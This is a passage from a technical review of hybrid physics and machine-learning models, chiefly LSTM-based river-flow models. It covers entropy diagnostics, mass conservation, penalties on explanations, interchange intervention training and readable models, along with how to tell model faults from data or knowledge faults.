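The opposite happened in basin 5003, where all three structures lowered the entropy below that of the pure LSTM, and SHM lowered it most. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues take this as a sign that SHM describes the basin reasonably well. However, Nonsense lowered the entropy more than the single bucket did, so even here a lower entropy does not show that a structure is realistic. The pure LSTM had the highest entropy in only 11 of the 671 basins. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues picked basins 5003 and 73014 to illustrate different rankings at similar scores.

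### What the entropy can miss

Low entropy can hide a bypass. The hybrid with Nonsense had its lowest entropy in the basin where the LSTM dismantled its structure. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusions. A wrong but flexible structure can be easier to transform than a rigid one that is merely too simple. They therefore recommend also plotting the parameters and the stored water, and treat low entropy as a sign of sound equations only if the parameters are nearly constant.

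A model can also bypass a store while keeping its parameters constant. For example, a linear store with $k$ fixed at 1 day empties completely every day. The threshold of zero in the synthetic test is a harmless example of the same effect. Investigators should therefore check the values of the parameters as well as their variation, and whether the level in each store responds to rain and drought.

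A second experiment shows that high entropy does not mean the LSTM has overridden the equations. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the LSTM vary only $\beta$ in SHM and kept the other seven parameters fixed. This model can depart far less from SHM than the one with eight varying parameters, and it scored only slightly better than SHM with fixed parameters. Yet its hidden states had much higher entropy. The researchers interpret this as more effort with less success, which is reasonable, but it means entropy measures how active the network is, not how much of the physical structure survives.

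Differences in the scale of the hidden states also make the entropies hard to compare. If two LSTMs made the same predictions, but one had hidden states half as large and output weights twice as large, that one's entropy would be lower by $64 \log 2$, or 44 nats. This is more than the gap between the pure LSTM and any of the hybrids. An LSTM cannot make this exchange exactly, but similar differences could arise because a pure LSTM returns a flow and a hybrid's LSTM returns parameters. The synthetic test is somewhat reassuring because the correct equations did lower the entropy there. Repeated training from different starting points would show how large the accidental differences are on real data.

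Errors in the data can raise the entropy even when the equations are right. If a rain gauge misses a tenth of the rain in windy weather, evaporation from a correct store must be lower on those days to produce the observed flow, and the LSTM can reduce it by changing $\alpha$. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues recognise that entropy always includes some of the disorder in the data. Comparing a hybrid with a pure LSTM on the same basin removes only part of this effect, because the pure LSTM can correct faulty rain directly, while the hybrid must do so through its parameters.

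The paper's referees raised several of these problems. *Reply to RC1* (2025) prints the objections of Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang with the responses. Their most important objection concerns equifinality. Because flow is the only training target, low entropy might mean only that the LSTM has found a set of errors that cancel out. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied that the LSTM had found simple and robust solutions in the synthetic test, accepted that a single target carries this risk, and left the question to a separate study. The reply is incomplete because the synthetic data contained no errors and because basin 73014 is an example of what the referees feared. The published paper adds, correctly, that entropy can distinguish between models that fit equally well, but the model with the lower entropy need not be the more realistic one.

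Blougouras and Jiang also asked whether the result depends on the size of the LSTM. According to the reply, the absolute values change with size, but the ranking of four of the synthetic models was the same with five hidden states as with ten. This check is useful but does not cover the real rivers.

Their question about unequal accuracy is harder to answer. The synthetic models all fitted equally well, but the three British hybrids did not, and the less accurate ones had lower median entropy. The hybrid with Nonsense may owe some of its low entropy to reproducing less of the river's behaviour. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues responded that they offer a diagnosis, not a rule for choosing models, and that they had selected their example basins for similar accuracy. That selection makes the analysis of basin 73014 less open to the objection than the statistics for all 671 basins. An anonymous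 referee, in *Review for HESS manuscript* (2025), likewise saw logical problems and doubted that the findings were conclusive.

The two named referees also objected that physical equations can help people understand a river even if they do not improve the predicted flow. The reply to this objection is convincing, because anyone who wants to interpret the soil store as soil water has to know whether it still works as a soil store after training.

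Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tried another kind of hybrid, in which a model with fixed parameters runs first and an LSTM receives its flow and storage as additional inputs. Adding the output of Nonsense lowered the entropy in nearly 80% of the basins, while adding the output of the more realistic models made little difference overall. A chain of three stores may help the LSTM by smoothing and delaying the rain for it, even if the chain doesn't describe the river correctly.

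### Penalising the learned part

A modeller can discourage an LSTM from overriding the equations by adding a penalty for changes in the parameters:

$$L_{\text{flow}} + \frac{\lambda}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{flow}}$ measures the error in the flow, $\theta_t$ contains the scaled parameters on day $t$, and $T$ is the number of days. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the hybrids described above. With a very large $\lambda$, the parameters become constant, and the scores should fall to about those of the fixed-parameter models. Training at several values in between would show how much accuracy each structure loses as the LSTM is allowed to vary the parameters less, and the loss should be small for a structure that relies little on the LSTM.

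The penalty does not catch a store that the network bypasses with a constant parameter, because it applies only to day-to-day changes. Penalising the parameter's distance from a trusted value would catch this, but only if such a value is available. Either penalty can also suppress real changes, such as slower drainage from dry ground.

Some designs restrict the LSTM more directly. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues describe a model by Feng and colleagues that keeps the recession parameters constant and makes up for the lost flexibility by running 16 copies of a conventional model side by side. This may leave less for the LSTM to correct, but Acuña Espinoza and colleagues warn that a large enough collection of stores begins to resemble an LSTM, whose memory cells also fill and empty. Restricting the learned part then achieves little, because the physical part has become almost as flexible.

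In other hybrids, the network adds a correction $g$ to the physical equation instead of setting its parameters:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - aS + g(S)$$

Suppose the true drainage is $0.02\,S$. The correct value $a = 0.02$ with $g = 0$ fits the data perfectly, but so does $a = 0.01$ with $g = -0.01\,S$. A penalty on the size of $g$ selects the correct value, because it favours the solution with the smallest correction from the network.

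This works only if the equation is complete. If people also pump 0.5 mm of water a day out of the catchment and the storage stays close to 100 mm, the correction is smallest when $a = 0.025$, because drainage of 2.5 mm a day accounts for nearly all the lost water. The drainage rate is then 25% too high, even though the network contributes almost nothing.

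## Deciding whether the model or the knowledge is at fault, and repairing it

The pumped catchment shows that a specification can be wrong even when a model follows it closely. A model can also be right when it departs from its specification. A mismatch can arise because the model learned something other than the intended knowledge, that knowledge is wrong or incomplete, errors in the data conflict with correct knowledge, or the test is faulty.

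Suppose a catchment's records show 1,000 mm of rain and 560 mm of river flow in a year. A satellite estimate puts evaporation at 500 mm, and the amount of water stored in the catchment is the same at the end of the year as at the start. An LSTM predicts the flow correctly, so it violates the recorded water budget by 60 mm. The rain gauges may have missed 60 mm of snow in windy weather, groundwater may flow in from the next valley, or the satellite estimate may be too high. In each case, forcing the model to balance the recorded budget would make its flow predictions worse.

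### A procedure for finding the cause

An investigator can separate the possible causes in four steps:

1. Run the test on a model that certainly complies with the specification. If this model fails, the test is faulty or measures something else.
2. Simulate error-free data from the specification, retrain the model on them and repeat the test. If the mismatch remains, the model or its training is at fault.
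3. Vary the quality of the data, either by adding realistic errors to the simulated data or by retraining on a different set of real measurements. If the mismatch grows and shrinks with the errors, they are at least part of the cause.
4. Vary the specification by dropping an assumption or adding a missing process. If the new version removes the mismatch and also predicts new data better, the original knowledge was probably wrong or incomplete.

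The first step is to confirm that a model known to comply with the knowledge passes the test, because otherwise a failure can't be interpreted. The next is to use simulated data to check whether the model can learn the knowledge at all, as in the synthetic test of Álvarez Chaves and colleagues. A model that passes this step may still be at fault, since clean data may be easier to learn from than real measurements.

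Data errors and missing knowledge are the hardest causes to tell apart. Looking for a pattern that only one of them would produce helps. In the example, gauges that miss snow would leave the water budget short after winter storms, while groundwater from the next valley would keep the river too high through a dry summer.

A better fit to the same data is weak evidence that a changed specification is right. An adjustable inflow could make up for the missing snow as easily as it could represent real groundwater. Measured groundwater levels would help distinguish these two explanations.

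### Mass conservation in river models

LSTMs that don't have to conserve water usually predict river flow better than conventional models, which do. Beven suggested in 2020 that errors in the rain and flow records might be the reason, because a model that must account for all the recorded water cannot correct for them. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 531 American catchments in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, comparing an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and SAC-SMA, a conventional model calibrated separately for each catchment.

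To vary the data, they ran every model with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet tends to give more rain in the eastern United States, so at least one of the two must be wrong there.

Their measure of long-term mass balance shows why the test itself needs checking:

$$\frac{\left|\sum Q_{\text{obs}} - \sum Q_{\text{sim}}\right|}{\sum Q_{\text{obs}}}$$

This measure compares total simulated flow with total observed flow, without accounting for rain. The mass-conserving LSTM conserves water exactly by design, yet its errors on this measure were similar to those of the ordinary LSTM. The measure therefore shows how accurately a model predicts total flow, but it cannot show whether the model conserves water.

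The table gives two other scores. Mutual information measures how much a model's predictions reduce the uncertainty about the observed flow.

| Score and rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
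| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

With Daymet rain, SAC-SMA predicted far too much flow in the east, and Frame and colleagues infer that Daymet probably overestimates the rain. Independent rain measurements would be better evidence, because this inference relies on a model whose equations are also in doubt. Both LSTMs nevertheless did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. A biased record can still be more informative than the alternative, and the networks had learned to allow for Daymet's bias.

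If data errors make conservation harmful, enforcing it should reduce skill more with the more biased rainfall data. The results fit this prediction. On the related Kling-Gupta efficiency, the ordinary LSTM beat the mass-conserving one in 323 catchments with Daymet but in only 249 with NLDAS. The effect was small, however. With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM's median efficiency was 0.12 above that of SAC-SMA, and enforcing conservation accounts for only about 0.01 of this gap. Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation appears to reduce skill but explains only a small fraction of the gap between the LSTM and the conventional model. Their mutual information figures are less clear-cut, since the constraint accounts for about two fifths of the gap on that measure.

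The constraint is also looser than it sounds, because the mass-conserving LSTM can send water to internal sinks that stand for evaporation and other unmeasured losses. In the example with 1,000 mm of recorded rain, it could produce the correct flow of 560 mm by sending 440 mm to the sinks instead of 500. It can remove excess recorded rain in the same way. The constraint seriously restricts the model only where the recorded rain is too low to supply the flow, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a stricter budget that also fixes evaporation would reduce accuracy.

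An investigator could use simulated data to measure how much the constraint worsens predictions. They could generate flow from Daymet rain with a conserving model, then train both LSTMs to predict this flow from NLDAS rain. As a control, they could train both on the original Daymet rain. The data would then balance exactly, so the constraint should not worsen predictions.

Frame and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the LSTM and SAC-SMA to SAC-SMA's equations other than mass conservation. This is plausible, but the training data may also explain part of the gap, because the LSTMs learned from all the catchments together while SAC-SMA was fitted to one catchment at a time. A cleaner test would start with a mass-conserving model and add one assumption at a time. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this by progressively adding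 hydrological processes to a single mass-conserving store.

### Choosing a repair

If the data or the specification is at fault, changing the model only hides the problem. If the model is at fault, the main repairs differ in what they guarantee:

| Repair | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The law holds for every input | Faulty data or a wrong law can force wrong predictions |
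| Penalty on explanations | None | An expert has to mark the relevant parts of the inputs |
| Interchange intervention training | At zero loss, the network follows the specified steps on the swaps that the loss covers | Needs a complete causal model and a site for each variable |
| Readable model | People can inspect and edit everything the model has learned | Hand-designed inputs and often lower accuracy |

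A hard constraint is the best choice when the law is certain and violating it would have serious consequences. Frame and colleagues give the example of global climate simulations, in which small losses of water add up. A model that lost 0.1% of its water each year would have lost almost 10% after a century.

### Penalties on explanations

Some knowledge concerns which parts of an input should matter. An expert might specify that a network must recognise horses by their bodies and not by a printed source tag. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed training networks to be "right for the right reasons" in 2017, and later methods of this kind minimise a loss such as

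$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\lVert a(x) - e(x)\rVert$$

where $a(x)$ estimates how much each pixel of the image $x$ contributed to the prediction and $e(x)$ is the expert's marking.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that most of these methods only penalise wrong reasons, and that doing so need not lead a network to the right ones. A network that can no longer use the source tag may switch to the poles in the background. Tao and Shokri add that estimates of pixel contributions are often unreliable and that the two parts of the loss can shift the weights in opposite directions.

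Their alternative switches between two training stages. In the first, the network trains on the labels as usual. In the second, an extra layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of a copy that shows only the region the expert marked. Because only this layer changes in the second stage, the two goals interfere less with each other.

To find out which rule the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri tested them on new shapes that share the rule. In one task, foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones, and the test images show the heads without bodies. In the other task, triangles point up or down, and the test images are pentagons cut from the middle of a triangle. The table gives the average accuracy of 30 networks. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

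| Training images | Test images | Labels only | Penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | Heads only | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Heads only | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 100 triangles | Pentagons | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The penalty gave no consistent benefit, which supports the criticism. But the comparison covers only one penalty method, on small networks and simple images. The new shapes also resemble the marked regions used in the second stage, which may favour the two-stage method. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a network use only the right reasons.

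### Training the network to follow the specified steps

Interchange interventions can also serve as a training method. The engineer assigns each variable in the specification to a site and trains the network to give the specified output after each swap from a source input $s$ to a base input $b$:

$$\sum_{b,s} L\left(\hat y_{b \leftarrow s},\; y_{b \leftarrow s}\right)$$

Here $\hat y_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's output after the swap and $y_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the specification's. This method trains the network to match the specification, rather than searching for a site in a finished network.

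*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* tests the method on images of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. In the training images, some digits never appear in certain positions. For example, the top right never contains a 1, 2 or 3. The test uses these missing combinations.

| Training | Test accuracy | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
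|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| With swaps within one position | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| With swaps between positions as well | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by moving digits | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

Swaps within one position produced a nearly perfect match with the specified steps on the training images, but the match disappeared on the test images. Swaps between positions fixed this because they let the network process, for instance, a 1 from the bottom left as if it were at the top right. Moving the digits in the images themselves worked almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from supplying the missing combinations.

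Interchange intervention training had a clearer advantage on a language task, in which a language model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Training on extra sentences gave perfect answers but a very low IIA. Interchange intervention training made both the answers and the IIA nearly perfect when the engineers placed the variable in the middle or later layers, so it corrected a mismatch in procedure that more data had not. It helped much less with a program that follows instructions in a grid world. The program correctly followed only 0.3% of the instructions that required a new direction, and 14.7% when it was also trained to predict the intermediate variables.

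The method imposes wrong knowledge as readily as correct knowledge, as Esponera and Cinà (2025) warn in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. Their own experiment illustrates the risk. They trained a network to predict blood sugar after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes, using a medical simulator with 13 variables as the specification. To fit the simulator to their network, they compressed its many time steps into one and deleted terms that made the variables in each of two pairs depend on each other. The trained network had lower errors than an ordinary one at all four prediction times, from 30 minutes to two hours.

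However, all the patients were simulated, so these results show that the network learned the simulator better, but not that it would predict real patients better. Esponera and Cinà used the simulator's 2008 version because its code was open. Low blood sugar is a serious danger of insulin treatment, but the number of episodes this version predicts does not fully match clinical trials, and a test on simulated patients cannot reveal this fault.

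### Models simple enough to read

Another option is a model whose learned functions people can inspect directly. Mitchell and colleagues used an explainable boosting machine to find overshooting tops, the domes that strong updrafts push above the flat top of a thunderstorm. For each point in a satellite image, the model calculates the probability $p$ of a storm top from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

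The three inputs $x_i$ are the cloud's brightness, texture and temperature. Each function is a table of scores that people can plot and change without retraining the model.

The plot for brightness had an unexpected peak at low values. Mitchell and colleagues first thought the model had learned to recognise shadows cast by storm tops, but the peak turned out to correspond to small low clouds and other dark areas. They flattened the peak and gave more weight to strong texture.

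Even in this model, a single plot can be misleading. The edited brightness function lowers the score of every dark point, but the joint function of brightness and temperature raises the score of points that are both dark and cold. This is how the model finds storm tops in shadow. Because the joint functions correct the errors of the simpler ones, they may not have a physical meaning of their own.

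It is hard to tell how much the editing helped. The share of labelled points that the model found rose from 7.0% to 14.4%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. But the labels mark active storm areas, which are much larger than the tops, so even a perfect detector of tops would score badly. The edited model also made more than twice as many detections, so a fairer comparison would lower the original model's threshold until it made as many.

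Readability helped more with diagnosis. The edited model confuses storm tops with other cold, textured clouds, and Mitchell and colleagues could see that this happens because the three inputs do not contain enough information to separate them, not because any function is wrong. Adding an input, such as the height at which the upper atmosphere begins, might make it possible to separate them. The drawbacks of this readable model are lower accuracy than more complex models and the work of designing the inputs. With their software, calculating the texture for a full satellite image would take about half an hour, while running the model itself takes six seconds.

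### Testing again after a repair

A repaired model can pass the test that revealed a fault and still have the fault. A network trained on interchange interventions can be expected to have a high IIA on similar swaps, just as a network trained on a residual has a small residual at its training points. The digit network that scored 99.5% on training images but 16.9% on test images shows that such a score may not hold on new inputs. A test of the repair should therefore check a consequence of the knowledge that the repair did not use, preferably under unfamiliar conditions. Tao and Shokri's test on images of heads without bodies is a good example.

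Editing by hand creates the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues found that too much fine-tuning made their model worse on other images. They recommend making the first edits using the training data, then checking them on separate validation data. They also kept the 2024 storms for a final test.

Even an independent test becomes less reliable when an engineer reuses it after each attempted repair. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing, and the engineer tries ten repairs that all fail to fix the fault. If the test results are independent, the chance that at least one of the repaired models passes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The engineer therefore needs a different test to check the model that passed.

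### What depends on the diagnosis

How well a network extrapolates depends on whether it has learned a river's behavior or a dataset's errors. Frame and colleagues' LSTM learned to compensate for Daymet's bias, and they tested it on Daymet rain from other years. If the dataset's producers corrected the bias, the network's adjustment could introduce an error.

A wrong diagnosis also affects how people interpret a model's internal quantities. The sinks of the mass-conserving LSTM combine evaporation with water that leaves underground and rain in the input data that never fell. Frame and colleagues suggest training the network on separate targets for losses to the air and to the ground. Without such measurements, the sinks can't be treated as a measurement of evaporation, even if the water budget balances.

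Frame and colleagues suggest that conservation laws may be a poor foundation for a theory of catchments, though they do not doubt that water is conserved. Their results do not establish this, because the mass-conserving LSTM predicted flow almost as well as the unconstrained one and much better than the conventional model. They also suggest that the faulty idea may be the catchment's fixed boundary, since groundwater can cross it. Testing this would require adding measured groundwater exchange to the water budget and checking whether the remaining mismatch disappears. Changing the rainfall data cannot test it, because the boundaries stay the same.
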